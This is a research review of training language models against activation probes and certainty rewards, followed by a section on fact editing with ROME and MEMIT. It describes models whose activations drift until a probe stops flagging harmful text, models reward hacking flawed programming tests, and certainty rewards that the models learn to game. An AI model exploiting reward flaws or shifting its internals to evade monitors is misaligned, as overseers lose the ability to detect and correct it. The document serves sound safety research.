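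To locate the change, the researchers copied five consecutive layers, ending at or just after the penalised one, from the penalised model into a model trained with ordinary DPO. This reproduced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy with almost no effect on the benchmarks. Copying single layers from above the penalised layer reproduced none of it. Although the penalty targeted how the rest of the model uses sycophancy, most of the change was in the layers that produce the activations. A fall in measured reliance on a concept therefore does not show that later layers have learned to ignore it.

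### Toxic replies with and without gradients

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two uses of probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that had not yet had safety training. A separate text classifier measured how many of the model's replies to toxic online comments were toxic, and linear probes predicted the classifier's output from the model's activations.

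For DPO, the original model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe picked the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. In the baseline, the text classifier made these choices. Toxic replies fell from 23 percent to 11 percent with the classifier, 14 percent with one probe and 15 percent with the average of ten probes. The table shows how well different probes worked on the trained models.

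| Chooser of DPO pairs | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of separate old probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with probes seems to have kept toxicity more readable than training with the classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected replies when probes choose the replies, but not when the classifier does. This explanation is doubtful because in both cases the trained model receives only pairs of texts, and the probe scores never enter its loss. The probes may have chosen pairs that differed more clearly along the toxicity direction. The difference in readability may also be noise, since each setting had one run and the trained models wrote few toxic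 replies to test the probes on.

They also added an attached score as a penalty during ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments. Fine-tuning raised the rate of toxic replies from 22 to 38 percent without the penalty and to 35 percent with it. With only 100 test prompts, the three-point difference could easily be chance. The training probes' AUROC was 0.974 without the penalty and 0.942 to 0.958 with it, and new probes scored 0.957 to 0.973. The attached score did little damage here, but it also had little effect on the model's behaviour.

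### Frozen and refitted probes

Libon and colleagues used attached scores throughout. They trained Mistral 7B and the abliterated Llama 3 8B for 50 steps with a frozen probe, a probe that was continually updated on the model's current activations, or a new probe fitted from scratch after every step. They also tried sets of 16 nonlinear probes that flagged a token as harmful if any probe in the set did.

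With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness stayed above 0.4. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had crossed the probe's boundary together, so the two kinds of answer were still separable. Refitted probes changed behaviour much more. On a set of harmful requests not used to choose the models, Mistral's harmfulness score fell from 0.73 to 0.06 with one probe and to 0.01 with 16. Llama's fell from 0.76 to 0.22 with one probe and to 0.05 with 16.

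A new linear probe could also still detect harmfulness in the models trained with refitted probes, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. Refitting the probes from scratch made harmfulness harder to detect in some later layers, but not in most of the network.

After training with the refitted probes, the models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. They more often changed the subject, wrote something that looked like an answer but was useless, or produced broken text. Broken text was especially common with Mistral.

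### The request about a bomb

In one example, the abliterated Llama 3 8B starts to provide a tutorial on making a bomb when asked for one. After training with a refitted probe, its response defines a "bomb" in cooking as an exceptionally tasty dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas.

The training could have changed how the model interprets the request, so that it no longer reads "bomb" as an explosive. It could instead have changed something closer to a value, so that the model still recognises a dangerous request but avoids helping with it. Either change would lower the probe's score, which covered only the words of the answer. The training data contained no example refusals to imitate, and answering a different question fits the abliterated model's tendency to comply.

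Libon and colleagues fitted a new probe to the trained model and applied it to a similar answer, a dessert recipe. The answer as a whole looked harmless, but the word "bomb" had the highest harmfulness scores. This might mean that the model still connects the word with danger. However, the probe had learned from examples in which every word of a harmful answer counted as harmful, so it would tend to react to words common in harmful answers, even in a recipe.

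Other answers make a simple misreading less likely. When asked to harass a colleague, the model wrote a message of support. When asked for a program that secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone's computer, it wrote code with suitable names that didn't mine anything. It responded to a question about how to make counterfeit money by rambling about the beauty of nature. No single change in what words mean would produce all of these answers. A better explanation is that training made harmful text unlikely, and the model wrote whatever else was likely after each request. It could do this without misunderstanding the request or being concerned about harm.

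The new behaviour was also easy to undo. Libon and colleagues fine-tuned one of the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has ordinary safety training, only went from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the extra training overrode a small update to a model that was harmful underneath. By contrast, removing the refusal direction barely changed the models trained with continuously updated probes, so their safer behaviour evidently didn't depend on that direction. Removing it from the original model raised harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76.

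Two simple tests would give better evidence of whether the model's reading of the word had changed. The first is to ask the model whether a prompt could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did. The second is to give it a prompt where misreading the word would matter, such as "I've found an old bomb in my garden. What should I do?" A model that now takes "bomb" to mean a dish might suggest how to serve it, while one that still recognises an explosive would tell the user to keep away and call the police.

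The same method had a different effect on honesty. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with refitted probes for deception and tested it on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained model objected that the dinosaur was real. Both models said it was real when asked without pressure, so in this case training changed how the model acted on its belief without changing the belief itself.

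The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best version and to report its score. New probes for dishonesty did much worse on MASK (AUROC 0.69 to 0.72) than on examples like those in training (0.98 to 0.99), but the gap was nearly the same for the original model. So the probes detected a narrower kind of deception than MASK tests, both before and after the model was trained.

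### Drift without gradients

Most of these experiments had only one run per setting, but Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each of theirs ten times in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let it earn full marks without solving them. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. A probe read the activations of the model being trained, and the model lost reward when the probe flagged an answer. The probe's score was detached, meaning that no gradients passed through it to the model.

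Representation drift is the probe's score (from 0 to 1) on the trained model's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. With a probe trained on other kinds of data, the average drift was −0.24 (95 percent confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). The same text therefore received a lower reward-hacking score, on average, after training, although no gradient had passed through the probe. In these runs, the drift appeared only after reward hacking had become common.

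Wong and colleagues then trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to exploit the flaw. When they repeated those three runs with this probe, drift was 0.0 (−0.01 to 0.01) and the model did not learn to reward hack. In seven new runs with the problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed most reward hacking, but drift was −0.32 (−0.36 to −0.27). A probe matched this closely to its training run would be impractical for a large model, because developers would have to do the run twice.

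Dropping flagged answers from training was more practical than penalising them, and it eliminated the measured drift. Some models still learned to reward hack, so a stable representation did not guarantee good behaviour. Stronger penalties reduced reward hacking more. They also tended to cause more drift, but penalty strength explained only about 6 percent of the variation in drift (*r* = −0.24).

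Reward hacking was also less common on easier problems. Without a monitor, it emerged in all ten runs on the hardest problems, compared with 60 percent on the easiest set. In a medical chat task, combining easier questions, a more sensitive probe and dropping flagged answers reduced sycophancy to its level in a version of the task without the flaw. A similar combination helped only slightly in a biography-writing task, where the probe missed most of the invented facts.

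### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "frozen". Libon and colleagues found that frozen probes fail, while Fel and colleagues got their best results with a frozen reader. A frozen probe can still read activations from the model being trained, and training can change those activations until harmful text gets a low score. With a frozen reader, the model being trained can improve its score only by writing different text.

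The next table compares the experiments by where the score came from and whether gradients passed through it.

| Experiment | Source of the activations | Score | Original probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Fel and colleagues | Trained model | Attached | Balanced accuracy 0.57 |
| Countdown, Fel and colleagues | Trained model or frozen reader | Detached | Balanced accuracy 0.87 to 0.90 |
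| Harmfulness, Fel and colleagues | Trained model | Attached | AUROC 0.58 to 0.64 |
| Harmfulness, Fel and colleagues | Frozen reader | Detached | AUROC about 0.84 |
| Toxicity, Wehner and Fritz | Trained model | Attached | AUROC 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Toxicity with DPO, Wehner and Fritz | Original model | Detached | AUROC 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Programming, Wong and colleagues | Trained model | Detached | Average score 0.24 lower |

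The DPO experiment on toxicity belongs with the frozen-reader experiments, although Wehner and Fritz don't describe it that way. The original model's activations determined which replies the trained model should prefer, so changes in the trained model could not affect those choices. This is a simpler explanation for why the probes kept working than a special property of DPO.

The studies also measured different things. If every score falls by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but average scores and balanced accuracy can change a lot. This kind of downward shift made the frozen probes of Libon and colleagues fail, and Wehner and Fritz think something similar happened in their fine-tuned models. A developer who flags answers using a fixed threshold would notice the failure, but it would not show up in AUROC alone.

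The two experiments with detached scores on live activations are harder to reconcile. In Countdown, the detached score did no more visible damage than the frozen reader, but in the programming task, clear drift followed. The form of the penalty may partly explain the difference. Fel and colleagues compared each answer's score with those of other answers to the same problem, so lowering all the scores equally would have left the rewards unchanged. Wong and colleagues mostly penalised answers that scored above a fixed threshold. If drift lowered every score, hacked answers could fall below the threshold and earn their full reward again.

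The tasks also differed in difficulty. Countdown had an easy honest solution, and the model found it quickly. The standard programming problems were hard, and the original model solved only about 20 percent of them, so the incentive to reward hack lasted longer. But task difficulty can't fully explain the difference in results, because the probe trained on earlier runs suppressed most reward hacking in the new runs and still had the largest drift. Testing both kinds of penalty on the same task would help separate the effect of the penalty from that of task difficulty.

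### Whether to train on internals

Zvi Mowshowitz's rule against "the most forbidden technique" would exclude nearly all of these methods. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that developers who train on behaviour can still use the model's written reasoning and activations as independent checks, but if they train on the activations, they have no deeper check left. Bad behaviour that seems to have disappeared may then only have become harder to find. The commenter also worries that AI companies will use such methods as soon as they seem useful and will assume they are harmless until someone proves otherwise.

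Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools, and that breaking a linear probe for one concept does not necessarily break nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts. Nanda also doubts that the check is reliable enough yet to be worth protecting no matter what, writing, "We don't have lie detectors that I trust." A training method may not need to be unbreakable, because gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. If the model can easily learn the desired behaviour, the penalty only has to be harder to get around than that behaviour is to learn. Countdown and the finding that easier programming problems lead to less reward hacking both fit this argument well.

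When Nanda wrote this in February 2026, it was unclear whether researchers could still fit a new probe after training a model against a frozen one, or how much harder a probe is to break when training doesn't use its gradients. Later experiments partly answer both questions. New linear probes worked in every language model described here, though not equally well. The original probes lasted much longer when training didn't use their gradients, but they can still drift, as the programming task shows.

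Nanda was more worried about probes that developers refit during training, expecting them to push models towards representations that no probe can read. This has not happened so far. In Mistral, linear probes could still read harmfulness after 400 updates against a constantly refitted probe. But these were short runs on small models, and frequent refitting did produce a nonlinear code in a small network. Nanda was predicting what would happen eventually, so these results are only weak evidence against the prediction.

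Other results support caution. A developer who trained against a frozen probe and then relied on it as a monitor would see an excellent score from a model that still helped with harmful requests. Wehner and Fritz also cite earlier work in which models learned to evade monitors. Refitting restored accuracy in these experiments, but it requires labelled examples, and a hidden motive is much harder to label than a toxic reply or a forbidden file access. Researchers can run old labelled transcripts through a new model, as in Countdown, but that only tests for the kinds of misbehaviour those transcripts contain.

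*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers could train on internals but should trust the result no more than the version from before that training, which they should also evaluate and publish. The essay compares repeated rounds of training to natural selection. Each round removes the bad behaviour that the tools detect, but further training for capabilities produces new bad behaviour, and the kinds that escape detection accumulate. None of the experiments above alternated between these two kinds of training. Checking the earlier version would also miss behaviour that first appeared later.

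Fel and colleagues argue that the risk calls for measuring these methods carefully, because each way they found for a probe to fail leaves a trace that another kind of probe can detect. They work at Goodfire, which promotes this kind of training and so has an interest in the answer. But their results include the clearest evidence of attached scores ruining a probe, and they say it is an open question whether the favourable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

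## Rewarding signals of truth and confidence

Most of the experiments so far penalised something developers want less of, such as harmfulness or cheating. To give a model a value by attaching reward to one of its concepts, developers would instead need to reward a signal they want more of. Researchers have tried rewarding a probe's estimate that a model has properly corrected a false claim, and rewarding a model's certainty about its own words. The correction signal stayed connected to accuracy in the one experiment that tested this, but the certainty signal tends to lose that connection as training continues.

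### Training a model to correct itself

Prasad and colleagues used a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) to reduce hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma first wrote long answers to about 21,000 factual questions on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. The answers contained an average of about 65 checkable claims each, and the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 23 percent of the claims unsupported.

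Four probes fitted to Gemini's grades then took its place during training, which worked as follows.

1. One probe marks the words in an answer that make up each claim.
2. Another probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false.
3. If that probability is high, Gemma receives the claim in a separate prompt. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short passage that does so.
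4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the passage. Using the copy's activations, one probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. Each estimates the chance that the passage deals with the error.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

The original Gemma also rates whether the passage is readable and on topic, and the reward multiplies the probe's score by these ratings. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so another term keeps the ratio of retractions to corrections near a fixed value. In one answer, Gemma credited the baseball player Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, some of them as a coach. The trained model added a correction that Ruth won seven, all as a player.

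Before training, when the researchers asked Gemma to reconsider its unsupported claims, it maintained 39 percent of them, and only 15 percent of its attempted corrections fixed the error.

Prasad and colleagues treat the probe scores as measures of what the model believes, and one comparison supports this interpretation. They had the untrained model write 256 passages about each false claim, then picked one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings out of ten. The passages picked by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contain information about quality that its stated ratings don't reflect. But the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, so they may partly predict which passages Gemini would accept rather than what Gemma believes.

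### What training contributed

The full system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model. This figure includes the effects of running the probes while the model answers, inserting corrections into the text, and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction.

| System | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model, no probes | 10% |
| Original model, probes and inserted corrections | 31% |
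| Trained model, corrections listed separately | 31% |
| Trained model, probes and inserted corrections | 57% |
| The same, with the best of 32 attempts | 58% |

With the same probes and inserted corrections, training raised the reduction from 31 to 57 percent. The trained model alone achieves only the 10 percent reduction. The largest part of the full 58 percent, about 35 points, came indirectly, because the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after a correction appears in it.

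The 10 percent is small, but it is the most relevant figure for installing a value. Gemma's ordinary answers became more accurate even though the reward applied only to passages it wrote when asked about a doubtful claim. Its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so saying less doesn't explain the improvement. Gemma may have made safer claims, which the count would not show.

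Training had little effect on other abilities. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time. Gemini also graded the hallucinations, so consistent errors in its grading could have affected both the reward and the result. The researchers checked samples of its grades by hand.

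### Whether the probes still work

To test whether the reward probes still worked after training, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 passages for each flagged claim. They ran the probes once on the original model's activations and once on the trained model's, and the rates of successful corrections and retractions were almost identical. The probes that detect false claims also remained useful on the trained model. Of the claims they flagged, 85 percent were false, although they found only 56 percent of all false claims.

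This agrees with the harmfulness experiments, where probes lasted longest when a frozen reader supplied the score. However, this test, like AUROC, depends only on ranking, so it would miss a uniform shift in the scores, and it covered only one training run. The researchers did not steer the trained model along the probes' features, so the result shows that similar passages still trigger the probes, but not that the features still have the same effects. Prasad and colleagues call the result "only a first data point" and accept that the model might learn to evade the probes if training continued past 360 steps.

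### Certainty as a reward

RLFR needs a large set of graded examples to begin with. Rewarding a model for being certain needs none, because the reward comes from the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, and self-certainty measures how far they are from being equal. If only two answers are possible, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, then

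entropy = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

self-certainty = −½ ln(2*p*) − ½ ln(2(1 − *p*)).

| Probability of the two answers | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.61 |

Trainers reward low entropy, which can't fall below zero, or high self-certainty, which has no upper limit. Neither measure depends on which answer is right, so a model that is 90 percent sure of the wrong answer scores as well as one that is 90 percent sure of the right one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, therefore says that an entropy reward is informative only if the model already assigns useful probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness.

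The reward for a whole response is the average score over its tokens. The score at each token is the same whichever token the model then picks, so a detached reward can favour one choice over another only if the model is more certain in the text that follows it.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) uses this fact in a toy example. A model begins its response with B, C or W, and only C is correct. The model is more certain of the next token after C than after B, and most certain after W. Training on self-certainty multiplies the probability of C by *e*^θ and that of W by *e*^(2θ), relative to B, where θ grows as training continues.

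| θ | B | C (correct) | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

At first, most of the probability that B loses goes to C, and accuracy rises. Later W takes over, and accuracy falls towards zero while average certainty keeps rising. The reward favours certainty in both phases, but at first the more certain option happens to be the correct one.

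### Early gains and later collapse

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using a method called Intuitor in which self-certainty is the only reward. The model wrote seven responses to each problem, and training favoured those with above-average self-certainty. Accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 rose from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, close to the 63.6 percent reached by rewarding correct answers. On a programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, whereas rewarding correct mathematics brought no improvement. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that accuracy and confidence rose together when low entropy was the reward.

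Part of such gains comes from better formatting. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same Qwen model on MATH500 during training with rewards of this kind. In the first 20 steps, correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but correct answers in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40 the total had fallen to 261, according to the paper's breakdown of the responses (its text gives 235, which is the number of wrong answers).

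Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. The untrained model often hesitates so long that it never gives a final answer. Training on certainty makes the model use words such as "but" and "wait" less often, which at first helps it finish. Later it commits to its first idea without checking it. The drop in these words fits the explanation, but it is only an indirect measure of confidence. Models that already knew a lot of mathematics kept improving for longer.

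In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards based on a model's certainty or on agreement among its answers. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, but in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models rewarded for self-certainty were among the slowest to degrade. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

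They also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. But training on problems where the model's most certain response was usually wrong still led it to correct answers on two other problems, where its confidence better matched correctness.

### Confidence and correctness during training

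A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. When it is 80 percent confident, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time. An overconfident model can still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so training can damage calibration while leaving confidence useful for ranking answers.

Early in training, a rewarded signal such as self-certainty still seems to indicate correctness. After Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained a model with Intuitor, it was more certain about all its answers to MATH500. Its self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of a model trained on correct answers.

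With longer training, the rewarded signal stops tracking correctness. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, which rewarded the most common answer among the model's attempts, the reward kept rising while that answer was correct less and less often. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B with Intuitor, self-certainty rose while accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero. These results don't include a calibration curve at each step, but they show that the same level of self-certainty no longer means what it did. A rule fitted at the start of training to convert self-certainty into a probability of being right would be badly wrong by the end.

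Rewarding correct answers also makes models overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared versions of one Qwen model on seven tasks and found them well calibrated after training on examples, but overconfident after reinforcement learning and DPO. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes this to the objective. A reward for correct answers does not favor keeping any probability on alternatives, so the best policy can put all of it on a single response. Some loss of calibration is therefore normal. The damage specific to certainty rewards is that the model also becomes confident in wrong answers and gives more of them.

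A reward can also target accurate confidence instead of high confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence *q* with its answer. The model earns a reward for being right, minus a penalty of (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right or *q*² if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for *q* = 0.7 but 0.30 for *q* = 1, so exaggerating its confidence lowers the expected reward.

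Evidence that this works in practice is mixed. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training for calibration reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.383 to 0.049 without lowering accuracy, apparently by using a signal the model already had. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a lightly tuned run of 437 steps with a reward for correctness and calibration left average stated confidence between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied from 69 to 81 percent. This kind of reward also requires knowing the right answers, a requirement that certainty rewards were meant to avoid.

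### Why the two rewards behave differently

RLFR takes its score from a frozen reader, whereas Intuitor takes it from the same model that writes the response. No gradient flows through Intuitor's score, but the model can still increase its reward by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate, like Dretske's rat, whose food dispenser is wired to its own visual system.

Freezing the reader doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhao, Kang and colleagues also tried computing self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 steps, the trained model began adding a second, already solved problem to its responses. This text was easy for the copy to predict, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Training with the live score stayed stable in the same experiment, perhaps because a changing score is harder to exploit with one trick, but the later collapses show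 that a live score can fail too. When the researchers used an attached score, increasing self-certainty directly by gradient descent, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

What the score measures therefore matters at least as much as where it comes from. RLFR trained its probes on passages that Gemini had checked against the web, so at the start a high score was evidence of a good correction. Self-certainty was never fitted to anything outside the model. RLFR also requires the passage to be on topic, which would discourage tricks like the extra solved problem. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which of them protected RLFR.

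Better use of the certainty signal can delay the damage. Lu and colleagues sort each response's tokens by certainty and compare responses at ten points in the ranking. A response earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses, each at eight or more points. On Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, the final model averaged 39.2 percent over 12 benchmarks, compared with 34.5 percent for Intuitor's best version. But the run lasted only 115 steps, too few to show whether the method avoids the collapse that He and colleagues saw after about 1,000.

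The two rewards are also only partly comparable, because confidence is a property of the model's output distribution, not a concept direction. A language model turns its last activations into one number per token, then turns those numbers into probabilities. If there are two possible tokens and their numbers differ by 1, the more likely token has a probability of 0.73. Doubling both numbers raises this to 0.88. A change to the final weights could double them without changing any earlier activation. Collapse under a certainty reward is therefore evidence that an indicator can stop indicating correctness once training rewards it, but not that a concept inside the model has changed its meaning.

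Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer can be used to predict whether a model will solve a problem, before it starts its response. Switching off the top 1 percent in an early layer of a Qwen model cut its accuracy on MATH500 from 75 to 37 percent, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. In two models trained separately from the same base with rewards for correct answers, these neurons overlapped more than expected by chance. The researchers caution that they may partly have selected neurons with unusually large activations. They did not reward the signal itself. Rewarding it, with the score taken from the model being trained in some runs and from a frozen copy in others, would test whether an internal signal of correctness stays reliable better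 than confidence does.

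## Editing a fact and its ripple effects

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly to replace a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, whereas a feature reward changes the model through many small updates. Because researchers know which fact they replaced, they can check what else changed. They call these other changes ripple effects, whether or not the new fact implies them.

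### Where a model looks up a fact

Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has two parts. Attention copies information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts that matter most when GPT-2 XL completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each sentence three times, first normally. In the second run, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, then measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

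Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, feedforward networks in the middle layers contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks work like a memory that takes in an encoding of the subject and returns facts about it.

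### The rank-one update

They tested this idea with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats *W*, the second weight matrix of one feedforward network, as a store of keys and values. A key *k* is the list of activations that enters *W* when the model processes a subject's name, and the value *Wk* is the matrix's output. If the columns of *K* are the stored keys and the columns of *V* are their values, then *WK* ≈ *V*.

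To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME looks for a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns a new value *v*\* for the tower's key *k*\*, while keeping the total squared error on the other keys, ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖², as small as possible. The solution is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

- *k*\* is the tower's key, averaged over about 50 short random texts that end with its name.
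- *v*\* is the new value. Gradient descent finds it while the weights stay fixed, by making "Rome" more likely after a prompt about the tower's city. A second term keeps the model's continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones.
- *C* = *KK*ᵀ describes how keys vary together. The researchers estimate it from Wikipedia text.
- Λ is the required change in the value, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, divided by a number that makes *k*\* return exactly *v*\*.

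ROME adds a matrix that is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one. Abliteration also makes a rank-one change, but it removes a direction from the output for every input, whereas ROME is designed to change the output for a single key.

The edit also moves the value of any other key *k* by the fraction (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)/(*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*) of the tower's change. Suppose the tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). If *C* is the identity matrix, the Louvre's value moves by 60 percent of the tower's change. If keys like the Louvre's are common in the sample text, *C* might instead have the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the fraction drops to about 9 percent. The edit therefore spreads according to how keys overlap and how common they are, regardless of which facts logically depend on the tower's location.

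The tower's key is also much the same whatever the question is about. When a sentence begins with the tower's name, the model computes the key before it reaches the word "city" or "height". So only the choice of *v*\* can change one of these properties without changing the other, and the method uses just one short prompt to protect the tower's other properties.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which GPT-2 XL had assigned low probability. After every edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answer should have stayed the same, such as the Louvre's location in Paris, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement reduced this to 40.4 percent.

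### Many edits at once

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME to thousands of facts, with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimises the squared error over old and new facts together. Its update to one layer's matrix *W*₀ is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

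The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the edited subjects. *R* = *M*₁ − *W*₀*K*₁ is the gap between the target values *M*₁ and the values the old weights *W*₀ return. *C*₀ is the average of *kk*ᵀ over sample text, multiplied by a constant (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly to protect old facts. With a single edit, the value moves only a fraction *q*/(1 + *q*) of the way to its target, where *q* = *k*\*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*\*. If *q* is 4, it moves 80 percent of the way.

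MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the needed change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

After MEMIT added 10,000 true facts to GPT-J in one batch, the model completed 96.7 percent of the edited statements correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. After ROME added the same facts one at a time, the model completed only 21.0 percent correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that accuracy on neighbouring facts also declines continuously when MEMIT makes its edits one at a time, although the model forgets almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

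### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy. It is near the Colosseum, not the Arc de Triomphe, and visitors in 1990 presumably paid in lire instead of francs. But the tower should still be 330 metres tall, and the Louvre should still be in Paris.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test for such consequences. The researchers took 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects from the Wikidata database, and wrote rules for what should follow from changing each kind of fact. Each edit came with about 19 to 27 test questions. They counted only edits that worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

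The table applies four of their tests to the tower and gives the average accuracy they measured on GPT-2 XL.

| Test | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The tower is in Italy | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | The river through the tower's city is the Tiber | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower is in Rome | 37.7% | 39.1% |
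| Other facts about the subject | The tower is 330 metres tall | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The last row is the most worrying because the edited model got about six in ten of these questions wrong, though the original model had answered them all correctly and the edit should not have changed the answers. This fits the design of the update, which changes the value the model retrieves for every question about the subject. The editing methods did much better with alternative names for the subject, with an accuracy of at least 86.8 percent in every setting. For example, a model edited to place "the Eiffel Tower" in Rome would usually place "la dame de fer" there too.

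Only a minority of failures repeated the old answer. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that Meta's LLaMA 7B got wrong after a ROME edit. The model gave the old answer to 20.5 percent of them, something like "unknown" to 45 percent, and a wrong or unrelated answer to the rest. Famous subjects were also harder to edit consistently, perhaps because more facts depend on them. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8 percent of logical consequences right for random facts but only 5.5 percent for popular subjects.

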